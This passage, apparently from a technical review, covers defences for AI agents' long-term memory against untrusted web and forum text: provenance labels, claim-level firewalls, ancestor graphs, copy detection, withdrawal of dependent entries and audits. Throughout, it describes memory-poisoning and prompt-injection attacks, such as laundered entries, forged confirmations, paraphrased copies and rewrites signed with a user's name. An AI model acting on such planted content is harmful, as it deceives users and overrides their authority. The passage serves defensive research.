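Louck assumes that a real system can label its channels correctly, which is harder to establish. If the ticket system is on the list of authoritative tools, customers' claims enter the store as trusted and the theorems offer no protection. The software must also identify which entries an action depends on. Louck acknowledges a gap here, because an agent could assemble a value in its context from several untrusted fragments.

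### Test results and scope

Louck compared five defences on eight language models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went ahead.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the text | 0% | 68% |
| Following derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking data within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Labels fixed on arrival | 0% | 0% |

Scoring the text stopped every direct attack, but against laundered attacks it was no better than no defence. The session-based defence did badly on both, but the comparison is harsh because such systems assume that long-term memory is clean. Louck's design had no failures in 192 trials of each kind of laundering, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 2%. It also allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed.

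A text filter that used a language model to rate entries for malice stopped all laundered attacks only at a setting that also blocked every legitimate action. At a setting that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of the attacks succeeded.

When Louck removed the option of confirming outside information, attacks still failed, but the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 96% to 77%.

Another test simulated an attacker who controlled some of the trusted sources. Controlling one source was not enough. When the attacker controlled two in the same trust domain, 67% of attacks succeeded if the software counted sources, but none succeeded if it counted domains. When the two sources were independent, 67% succeeded with either method, unless the software required a third source.

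The design protects the agent's actions rather than its beliefs, so the agent may still answer PostgreSQL if the developer only asks which database the project uses. Louck considers false answers mitigated, because the agent can show where the entry came from, but reports that they remained common under every defence. The wrong export script might also get through, because the benchmark counts only payments, transfers, purchases, settings changes and data sending as consequential actions.

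A correct origin label is not always enough to authorize an action. Suppose a user writes "pay the invoice" and then "wait, don't pay it", and a summary drops the second message. The first message is still correctly labelled as the user's. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a stricter gate that requires all of the user's messages in a session, in their original order. It rejects histories with omitted, repeated or reordered messages, which a check of origin alone would accept.

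### A firewall for claims and a graph of ancestors

If a note combines the user's preferred file name with a forum claim about a database, Louck's rule makes the whole note untrusted. The memory firewall that Xu and colleagues built applies the rule to each claim separately. If q is a claim that an action depends on, then

authority(q) ≤ the lowest authority among the sources that support q

The file name can therefore keep the user's authority while the database claim remains untrusted. The drawback is that the software has to work out which source supports which claim. It uses explicit links where they exist and otherwise compares details such as addresses and file names. If several entries match, it uses the trust level of the least trusted one.

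The firewall then compares the claim's authority with the risk of the action. A claim from outside text is enough to permit reading, but purchases, password changes and other actions with external effects need a confirmation that the platform has recorded.

In the largest test, with 3,680 web pages, the firewall blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action, while 60.9% of attacks got past a prompt filter. However, Xu and colleagues paired the hostile pages with unconfirmed actions and the harmless ones with confirmed actions, so a program that only checked for confirmation would also have scored perfectly.

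The tests with damaged labels are more informative. With 20% of the provenance missing, the firewall still stopped every attack but allowed only 81.4% of legitimate actions. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that several agents share. A graph links each entry to its sources, its author and the entries it came from. The system first removes entries that the agent is not allowed to read, then ranks the rest by similarity multiplied by a trust score. The trust score is a product of several factors, and an untrusted ancestor multiplies it by 0.25.

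An answer needs support with a trust score of at least 0.30, and a high-risk action needs 0.85. With the default value for the author's reliability (0.95) and the largest bonus for high-trust ancestors (1.2), an entry with an untrusted ancestor can reach at most

0.25 × 0.95 × 1.2 = 0.285

An answer based only on such entries therefore always needs a further check before it passes. This protects answers as well as actions, but it treats true and false forum comments the same way.

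The test used 2,700 synthetic tasks. One comparison system had the same information about each entry but did not check the entry's ancestors. Attacks with poisoned entries succeeded 36.4% of the time against that system and never against MAP-Graph, which is good evidence that inheritance adds protection beyond labels on single entries. The reported task success of 95.0% is based on lenient scoring. When the system should not simply have allowed the action, any safe response counted as a success. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of tasks.

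| | Louck's design | Firewall | MAP-Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the label | A whole entry | A single claim | An entry linked to its ancestors |
| What else the system tracks | Independence of trusted sources | User confirmations and the risk of each action | Reading permissions and withdrawn sources |
| How untrusted information can support a high-risk action | Two independent trusted sources or the user's approval | The user's confirmation | It cannot |
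| Main test | Eight models with attacks across sessions | 3,680 web pages and several smaller sets | 2,700 synthetic tasks, with memory cleared after each |

### How to count independent sources

The operator of a store can check by hand whether two company registries are independent, but for thousands of web pages, software has to infer it from the content. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that two sources with the same false values have probably copied. Shared true values are weaker evidence of copying, because both sources may simply be right.

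Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) show how to calculate this in *Data Fusion*. A is the accuracy of each source, n is the number of possible wrong values, and c is the share of a copier's values that are copied. The table uses the invented figures A = 0.8, n = 10 and c = 0.8.

| Two pages give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | A² = 0.64 | cA + (1 − c)A² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
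| The same false value | (1 − A)²/n = 0.004 | c(1 − A) + (1 − c)(1 − A)²/n = 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | 0.356 | (1 − c) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

Suppose seven pages list the database a project uses. Five list PostgreSQL, because one contained an error that was copied into the other four. Two correctly list MySQL. A simple vote gives the wrong answer by five to two.

The software then compares the pages on ten other facts. Any two PostgreSQL pages share seven true values and three errors, so the evidence for copying is 1.2⁷ × 40³, or more than 200,000 to 1. The two MySQL pages share eight true values and differ on the other two facts, which gives 1.2⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.17 to 1. If copying and independence seemed equally likely before the comparison, the probability that one MySQL page copied the other is about 15%.

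Each page's vote now counts only to the extent that the page probably did not copy the value from a page already counted. The first PostgreSQL page gets a full vote, the next gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the third 0.2², and so on:

PostgreSQL: 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.0016 ≈ 1.25

MySQL: 1 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.15) = 1.88

MySQL wins. If the pages differed in accuracy, the more accurate ones would also get more weight.

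The example assumes that the software knows which shared values are errors. In practice, Dong and colleagues have to estimate this. They start by giving every source the same accuracy, then repeatedly estimate who copied whom, which values are true and how accurate each source is, until the accuracy figures settle. They allow for copying from the first round, because a widely copied error could otherwise win the first vote and make the sources repeating it look accurate.

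The method was tested on author lists for computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, and 100 of the books were checked against their covers. Simple voting was right for 71% of the books. Allowing for differences in the bookstores' accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The full method, which also recognised similar author lists, reached 89%. A vote among only the ten most copied bookstores was right 58% of the time, so being copied often was not a sign of accuracy.

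The method needs sources that cover many of the same facts. Only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of bookstores had ten or more books in common, and when a forum account has a single comment, there is nothing to compare. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the principle fails when sources copy from a good source, because they then share few errors. Such copies could pass as independent until the good source makes a mistake.

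Comparing the wording of reports can help when they share too few facts. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found near-copies from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 news articles. They also gave language models reports with false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims when it saw one report and 90% when it saw three identical reports. Adding a note that all three came from one source made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did respond to the note, but it then rejected true claims as well.

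A rule that accepts a claim after two apparently separate sources is easy to defeat. The researchers' detector caught 92% of lightly edited copies. If somebody posts ten copies, the chance that at least one looks like a new source is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57%

More copies raise this further. In their simulation the rule also rejected half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them.

Showing a model one report from each group of copies and letting it judge the claim worked better. On 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, this reduced the share of copied falsehoods that phi4 accepted from more than half to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

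Comparing the wording of reports linked none of the copies that language models had rewritten. Metales and colleagues therefore also measured how many of a report's names, dates and figures were missing from an earlier one. This measure identified 81–91% of the rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of article pairs that journalists had based on the same source, such as a press release. It also cannot detect when people agree on a falsehood and write separate accounts of it.

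Agents that agree may not be independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents with the same underlying model, documents or tools may provide much less evidence than three independent agents would. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that accepts corroboration only if the chains of sources differ in their authors, model families and upstream sources. The system did not raise trust in any of the eight cases designed to test this rule, but the weak claims in those cases had been made weak artificially.

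### Does distrust spread to everything?

If derived entries always inherit the least trusted label among their sources, the untrusted label spreads to new entries and is never removed. Suppose 10% of a store's entries are untrusted and the agent writes each new note from five random entries. A note is trusted only if all five are, which happens 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If the agent then summarizes those notes five at a time, only about 7% of the summaries are trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns that labels lose their purpose once every piece of data carries all of them.

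Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this with groups of agents on tasks of up to 20 linked tool calls. Their labels marked sensitive rather than untrusted information, but spread by the same kind of rule. The labels spread more slowly when agents could communicate directly, when there were more agents, and when only a few handled the sensitive calls, but none of these measures stopped the spread. The simulation had no way to lift a label, so it supports the objection to inheritance without exceptions. It does not apply directly to Louck's design, in which trusted sources or the user can authorise an action.

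Finer labels also slow the spread. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), giving a whole session its worst label is safe but impractical, because everything from the session then has that label. Labelling each item separately is far more usable, but hostile text that blurs the boundaries between sources may receive too high a label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) mentions another approach, in which software identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, so the new response needs to inherit only their labels.

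The drawbacks of spreading distrust also depend on what a label restricts. Karunanidhi's ranking penalty hid genuine but untrusted answers, whereas Louck's labels still let agents use such entries in answers, so the main drawback is more requests for approval. Nobody has measured how often two independent trusted sources are available for routine actions, so the number of requests in practice is unknown.

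Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that critics of strict labels should compare labelled agents with ones that ask for approval before every consequential action, as many real agents already do. Labels reduce the number of approval requests, because the software can skip the request when an action depends only on trusted data. Earlier tests, in which strict labels reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 30%, compared labelled agents that could not ask for approval with unprotected agents that never had to.

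| Agent, using the model o3-mini | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic labels | 35.5% |
| Labels, with untrusted text hidden from the planner | 50.1% |
| The same, with a planner that knows the rules | 59.1% |

The last of these agents also needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than the first, partly because it can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

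These were separate tasks rather than months of accumulated notes, and the count assumed users would approve the necessary actions. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without much thought. Endorsing the email also makes everything in it trusted at once. A user might notice a suspicious instruction in the to-do list but is less likely to notice that one item names the wrong database.

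## Designing a knowledge store for untrusted text

A store that takes in forum comments has to keep the useful ones easy to retrieve and let its owner undo the damage when one proves false. None of the systems described so far does both well, but together they supply most of the parts needed. Each choice in the design below is classed as tested, borrowed or proposed. A tested choice is supported by at least one experiment, usually with artificial attacks or deletions. A borrowed choice is one that curators have long relied on but whose effect in an agent's store nobody has measured. All other choices are classed as proposed.

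### A record for the forum comment

Suppose the agent reads the comment about PostgreSQL on 20 May 2026. The store already holds entry A, from January, in which the developer said that the project uses MySQL. The new record, entry B, looks like this:

| Field | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The project uses PostgreSQL | Borrowed from Wikidata's statements |
| Exact source passage | "I think they moved from MySQL to PostgreSQL in the spring release", with the account, the date of the post, the thread's address and an archived copy | Borrowed from Wikidata's references |
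| Channel | Public web page, untrusted | Tested |
| Evidence code | Hedged report by an unidentified person | Borrowed from the Gene Ontology |
| Date true | From the spring release, no known end | Borrowed from Wikidata's qualifiers |
| Date stored | 20 May 2026 | Borrowed from the Gene Ontology |
| Parent entries | None | Tested |
| Status | Disputed, because of entry A | Borrowed from Wikidata's ranks, with new values |

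Software can fill in the channel, the address and the storage date without interpreting the text. A language model has to read the text to write the claim and choose the evidence code, so the commenter has some influence over both. A comment that opens with "Official announcement from the maintainers" might get a better code than it should.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, tested a way to prevent this. Their system sorts claims into five kinds by how far they bind the agent. The weakest is a description of what some source said, and the strongest is a permission. The channel sets a ceiling, and a claim counts only as the lower of the two:

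effective level = min(kind of claim, ceiling set by the channel)

SAFE-Mem never treats text from a web page as more than a description. To try to get round this rule, the researchers rewrote every attack in Dash and colleagues' benchmark, for instance by signing a document with the user's name. The most effective rewrites raised the success rate by 8 to 20 percentage points against unprotected agents, but by at most 1.4 points against SAFE-Mem. The source of a text should similarly limit how strong an evidence code an agent can give it.

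Storing the exact passage preserves hedges such as "I think" and lets a later reader judge whether the claim follows from the passage. The store also keeps an archived copy because pages change. *MemShift* (2026) reports that only one of the memory formats it compared can record which version of a document an entry came from, and that format has no rule for what to do when the document changes.

If several people share the store, each record also needs a list of who may read it. In MAP-Graph, Wang and colleagues let a reader see a derived entry only if that reader may see all its sources, so a summary cannot reveal somebody's private note.

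### Conflict and correction

According to entry B, the project moved in the spring. This contradicts the assumption that the developer's January statement still holds, but not the statement itself. If the store always let the newest claim override older ones, it would give entry A an end date in the spring, and anyone able to post in the thread could cause any of the developer's statements to be marked as outdated.

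*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that compares the authority of sources. It lets two values coexist if they held at different times. If the periods overlap, it normally accepts the claim from the more authoritative source, or sets the new claim aside for the user to review if the sources are equally authoritative. SAFE-Mem also accepts the more authoritative claim, but keeps the other one available and marks it as contested. That suits the forum comment better, because the comment may be the first sign of a real change. Under the proposed rule, an entry can raise a doubt about another from a more trusted channel but cannot set that entry's end date.

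*TRACE* (2026) describes a broad search for possible conflicts, followed by a stricter check against the original observations. A shared topic alone is not enough reason to doubt a stored entry. For example, a later conversation about train travel does not cancel an itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old one.

Here is how the entries might develop:

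| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | The developer says that the project uses MySQL | A is accepted |
| 20 May | The agent reads the forum comment | B is disputed and A stands |
| 10 June | The agent writes a three-sentence project overview (C) and some connection instructions (D) | One sentence of C and all of D depend on B and inherit its label |
| 1 July | The developer asks for the export script, and the agent consults the installation guide for the June release, which requires MySQL | The guide becomes entry E, and B is rejected |
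| 1 July | The software withdraws whatever depended on B | C loses one sentence and D is no longer current |

The software should require the check on 1 July, not leave the decision to the model. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) cites a study in which agents that could do only limited checking concentrated on the memories that supported their existing plan. An agent that had already started writing a PostgreSQL script might therefore never open the guide.

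Entry B stays in the store with the reason for its rejection, as a deprecated value would in Wikidata. Otherwise the agent could reread the thread in August and save the same claim again. If the comment had been right and the project had later moved back to MySQL, B would get an end date instead of a rejection. *PACMI* (2026) makes the same distinction, because a superseded record is still the correct answer to a question about the past.

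### Withdrawing what depended on the error

Rejecting an entry does not remove copies of it from other entries. Yang and colleagues traced instructions they had planted in five memory systems and found copies in all of them. In 18–40% of the later tasks that retrieved planted text, at least some of that text came from entries the system had written or altered after the original. The share was 37–63% when the researchers had tuned the text to the memory system. False facts may spread at a different rate, but their copies would also remain after the original was deleted.

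*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured how much a better record helps. A language model built a graph of 24,381 entries from 300 abstracts of cancer papers, 61 of which had been retracted. The usual clean-up, which deletes only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers, reduced the share of searches with an invalid entry in the top ten from 32.2% to 28.0%.

Choudhary instead had the model list an entry's support at the moment it wrote the entry. The list contains one or more sets of evidence, S₁, S₂ and so on, each of which should be sufficient by itself. If W is the material withdrawn, an entry survives when

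Sᵢ ∩ W = ∅ for at least one i

which means that at least one set contains nothing withdrawn. The only support for the connection instructions is {B}, so they go. The claim that the project uses MySQL has two sets, {A} and {E}, and would survive if the developer admitted to having guessed in January. Following these lists reduced the share of contaminated searches to 0.8%, and the calculation took milliseconds.

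The lists are the model's own account of its reasons, so Choudhary checked them by removing the cited evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. After the retractions, the lists for whole summaries gave the wrong answer two thirds of the time, always by keeping a summary that should have been removed. When the model had to list support for each sentence separately, its lists were right in 88–100% of cases. Software could then remove individual sentences and keep 33 of the 35 affected summaries. Under this rule, the model also wrote more and shorter sentences, 857 of about 7 words each compared with 181 of about 16 before.

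A cruder method, deleting every entry with any link to the withdrawn material, did almost as well. It left no contaminated searches and lowered recall by at most 1.6 percentage points. Recall would probably fall further in an agent's store, where one note may draw on dozens of others. Rebuilding the whole graph without the retracted papers was not a solution, because two builds from identical abstracts differed in 29,475 entries, nearly five times as many as the retractions affected.

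*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) marks an entry as stale if it strictly required the withdrawn claim and as uncertain if the claim only gave it some support. If the agent has also acted on the error, MemTX reverses those actions where possible and records the rest, so the developer would at least learn which reports contained old figures.

All of this depends on recording links in time. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system never repairs an entry whose derivation was not recorded. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that copies can survive in logs, cached prompts and embeddings, and that a summary that discards its sources removes the links a later deletion would need to follow.

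### Refuse, keep apart or label

Many useful claims have no better source than a forum comment. A store can refuse them, keep them apart from the entries it normally retrieves, or admit them with a label. Curated databases provide examples of each approach: Wikipedia generally refuses forum posts, UniProt keeps unreviewed protein entries in a separate tier, and ClinVar displays submissions without stated criteria but gives them no stars.

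SAFE-Mem is the closest test of these rules in agent memory. An attack counted as successful if the agent endorsed or acted on planted content, but not if it only reported what a page said. Recall is the share of things users explicitly asked the agent to remember that it could later answer questions about.

| Rule for outside text | Attack success, GPT-5.6-terra | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Recall, GPT-5.6-terra | Recall, GPT-4o-mini |
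|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Refuse | 2.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Keep apart | 2.6% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |
| Admit with a label | 6.2% | 19.6% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

For the second row, the researchers ran Louck's design at its strictest setting, which withholds everything derived from outside text. Recall collapsed because users often ask an agent to remember something while showing it a document, and the strict rule then withholds the user's words along with the document's. SAFE-Mem avoids this by labeling each sentence separately. The second row also comes from a simpler memory system, so only the last two rows are a clean comparison of rules.

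A knowledge store can keep untrusted text separate without rejecting it. With GPT-4o-mini, SAFE-Mem stored the planted claim in 57.6% of attack cases but retrieved it for the attacker's target question in only 2.8%. Stored claims remained available for questions about what the page had said.

The recall figures do not measure how many forum facts each rule loses. Suppose informal text is the only source for 100 of an agent's next 1,000 questions, with one comment answering each, and 80 of those comments are true. Refusing to store the comments loses 80 correct answers and prevents 20 wrong ones. Labeling them keeps all 100 available, and the result depends on how the model treats labeled comments. Storing them separately loses as much as refusal, unless the agent may consult them when the main store has nothing.

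The table's last row shows the harm that exception does. In this benchmark, the labelled version differed from the separated one only when no permitted entry could answer. This happened for 0.1% of the harmless requests, but for 31% of the attacks on GPT-5.6-terra and 21% on GPT-4o-mini. Subjects on which the store has no entries are the easiest for an attacker to fill. On LoCoMo, the conversation test with no attacker, the labels raised accuracy by nearly three percentage points.

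The proposed policy therefore keeps informal claims separate from the main store by default. The agent may quote them, with their source, when a question has low stakes and the main store has no answer, but may not base a consequential action on them. It makes sense to refuse claims outright from sources with a record of deception. A user can also promote a claim by asking the agent to remember it. When Li, Kang and colleagues paired 249 genuine requests of this kind with hostile documents, the requests never promoted the planted text. But SAFE-Mem does not try to detect plain false statements, so a user who promotes a false claim gives it their own authority.

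### A cap on untrusted entries

A store that retrieves informal claims needs some way to limit them. A score penalty large enough to keep out false entries also excluded every genuine answer that came from an untrusted channel. Karunanidhi instead proposes a cap on the share of retrieved text that untrusted entries can fill, however similar they are to the question, but had not built one.

The size of the cap matters. In the poisoning experiment, three false entries took 3 of the 15 places for every question, or exactly 20%, so a cap of 20% would have changed nothing. A cap of one place can be compared with the stronger penalty:

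| Situation | Penalty (measured) | Cap of one place in 15 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted answer, three false entries | 1.3 false entries on average | 1 false entry |
| Untrusted answer, no attack | No genuine evidence retrieved | Up to 1 piece of evidence |
| Untrusted answer, three false entries | Not tested | Probably 1 false entry and no evidence |

The cap would help most in the second row, where questions that need only one entry could still be answered. It is weakest in the third row because it limits the amount of false text but doesn't help distinguish true comments from false ones. The false entries there resembled the questions more closely than the genuine evidence did, so one of them would usually take the only place.

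It is also unclear how much harm one false entry can still do. In the experiments with copied news reports, one small model accepted a single false report far less often than three identical ones, which gives some reason to hope the harm is limited.

The store should search trusted and untrusted entries separately. Suppose an attacker adds 50 false entries on one subject, and they take all 15 places in a combined search. Trimming the list to one untrusted entry afterwards would leave one false entry and no genuine ones. With separate searches, the model would get 14 trusted entries and one untrusted one. SAFE-Mem similarly filters entries before ranking them. Attacks on it succeeded between 6.2% and 7.1% of the time as the researchers varied the number of entries retrieved.

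Nobody appears to have published a test of the cap since Karunanidhi proposed it in August 2026. The most similar defences limit similar documents instead of untrusted ones. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that general filters for variety barely reduced attacks that used several coordinated documents. A detector for tight clusters of documents did better, but it also lowered accuracy on some harmless questions, and for 80% of those, all the evidence was in the cluster it flagged. A cap based on channel would not penalise evidence for being similar, but it would still fail when an answer requires several untrusted entries.

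*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that no filter at entry can contain coordinated documents, because they look like ordinary interest in a topic. Its detection rate rose from 4.2% to 100% once the detector also had access to which questions people asked and whether one recent cluster dominated the results. The signal was weaker for subjects that people often ask about. A store could combine such a detector with a cap, but this is also untested.

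### Auditing the store by sampling

Neither a cap nor a label shows how many entries are wrong. For that, somebody has to check a random sample, as curated databases have done. If a share p of all entries is wrong, the chance that n random entries contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

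For n = 300, p is 0.99%, so finding no errors in 300 entries puts the rate below about 1%. Estimating a rate takes a larger sample. To get within a margin d of a rate near p, the auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

entries, where 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.02, this gives 456.

| Goal | Entries to check |
|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below 5%, if no errors turn up | 59 |
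| Show that the rate is below 1%, if no errors turn up | About 300 |
| Estimate a rate near 5% to within 2 percentage points | About 460 |
| Estimate a rate near 5% to within 1 percentage point | About 1,800 |

The size of the store hardly affects these numbers unless the sample is a large part of it. But if forums supply 5% of the entries, a sample of 460 will include only about 23 from forums, too few to estimate their error rate well. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample for each channel. A further sample, weighted by how often the agent retrieves each entry, would show what share of its retrievals return an error.

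Errors in entries from the same thread may be correlated, which means a larger sample is needed. If each source contributes m entries and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five entries per source and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so a sample of 460 entries would have to grow to about 830. Clustering made little difference in the two genome databases. Keseler and colleagues sampled by gene and estimated standard errors of 0.62 and 0.78 percentage points, while the formula for independent facts gives 0.62 and 0.81. Clustering could have a much larger effect in a store filled from a few long forum threads.

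For each entry, the checker should record separately whether the source passage supports the claim and whether the claim is true now. Checkers make mistakes, so auditors should recheck some of the entries they pass as well as the errors they report. Keseler and colleagues reviewed the errors their validators reported but describe no such review of the facts the validators passed. Reviewing only the reported errors can lower the measured error rate but cannot raise it. If checkers catch only 80% of errors, a sample of 300 entries in which they find none puts the error rate below 1.2%, not 1%.

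### What automatic checkers can take over

Programs are good at finding broken records. EcoCyc runs 19 of them to look for problems such as nonexistent identifiers and map positions beyond the end of the genome. Keseler and colleagues doubt that these programs would find the factual errors that human validators found. In an agent's store, similar programs could confirm that the quoted passage is still on the page, that no entry has a better label than its parents, and that no current entry depends solely on a rejected one.

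Such checks can find failures that a review of the model's reasoning would miss. During Choudhary's experiments, the software treated a usage-limit message as the model's answer and reused it for 1,123 prompts. Two of the resulting graphs contained no extracted facts, although their summary statistics looked normal. A simple rule against saving an empty graph caught the problem.

Language models can do part of the work of comparing a claim with its source. In a fairly clean store, most of the entries they flag would be false alarms, so they should flag entries for a person to review rather than delete them. Choudhary's method of removing the evidence and asking the model again can test whether the recorded links are accurate. It cannot show whether the remaining sources justify the claim, because the model may repeat the claim from its training. No program can determine from the forum comment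 alone which database the project uses.

### What current memory products record

Zep, a commercial memory service, comes closest to the record described here. According to Zep (2026), the product keeps each source word for word and links every derived fact to all its sources. The customer's software can label a source, and the labels carry over to the facts derived from it. For each search, the customer chooses whether a fact counts as verified if any of its sources is verified or only if all of them are. For example, an unverified report of a penicillin allergy should still stop a prescription, while a record of consent to surgery should count only if all its sources are verified.

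According to Zep's *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, each fact has four timestamps, which record when it became true, when it stopped being true, and when the system learned of each change. A newer claim still displaces an older one in current results, so by default the forum comment could displace the developer's statement. Zep keeps the old fact, but deleting the false source does not restore it. Deletion also doesn't change the wording of summaries that the false source shares with other sources, and Choudhary found that errors tend to survive in such summaries.

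GitHub's memory for Copilot avoids much of this because the agent rechecks each fact's citations. It checks them against the current branch, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*. Repository owners can also review and delete stored facts, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory* describes trust levels and a cryptographic signature on each entry. The signature reveals later tampering, but not whether the original statement was true. Protection against tampering is still unusual, and Wang and colleagues found few reports of it in their survey of agent records.

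Other systems offer less control over removal. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) notes that A-MEM, an open-source memory system, has no way to delete an individual record so that an auditor could verify the deletion. Kumiho, a system described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), keeps every version of a memory and hides deprecated ones from ordinary searches, much as Wikidata does. According to the same survey, it is an open question how reliably any of these systems removes information that depended on a deleted source.

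### Cooperative curators and hostile sources

Curated databases are a poor guide to the error rates to expect from an agent. Their contributors mostly want to help, and experts decide what goes in, whereas an agent reads text from people who may want to deceive it and has no curator to ask. The low error rates in the two genome databases came from trained scientists reading research papers, so they don't show how accurately a model would read a forum.

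Practices that rely on good faith can fail on untrusted text. ClinVar can give a second star for agreement because the laboratories identify themselves, but on the open web one person can write all the agreeing comments. Li, Kang and colleagues tested a defence that compares retrieved memories with each other, using attacks that repeated the planted claim in five paraphrased copies. On GPT-4o-mini, 68.1% of these attacks succeeded against it, compared with 7.5% against SAFE-Mem, which ignores repetition. An evidence code has the same weakness if the text being judged can influence it, so the design sets a maximum for the code.

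Dates, source passages and links to parent entries are useful whether a commenter lied or made a mistake, provided that software writes them and the commenter cannot change them. Keeping these records is also easier for agents than for people. Protein databases often failed to record where a description came from because that meant extra work for people, while Choudhary's model wrote its lists of support for the whole graph at an estimated cost of 30 cents.

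The difference is also smaller than the objection implies, because Wikidata and Wikipedia let almost anyone edit, including vandals and hoaxers. Both sites handle this partly by making every change easy to reverse, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and an agent's store has far fewer readers.

If a store withdraws everything that depended on a rejected entry, an attacker can try to get a true entry rejected, a problem that scientific curators seldom face. For example, a forged notice that the installation guide was wrong could remove entry E and every script based on it. The proposed safeguard is to require at least as much authority to withdraw an entry as to accept it.

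Perhaps nobody can replace the expert for a general scientific claim. But the facts an agent most needs to store concern one person or one project, and the user is often the best expert available on those. The developer could resolve the conflict between entries A and B by checking the reporting tool's connection settings, provided the agent asks before it writes the script.
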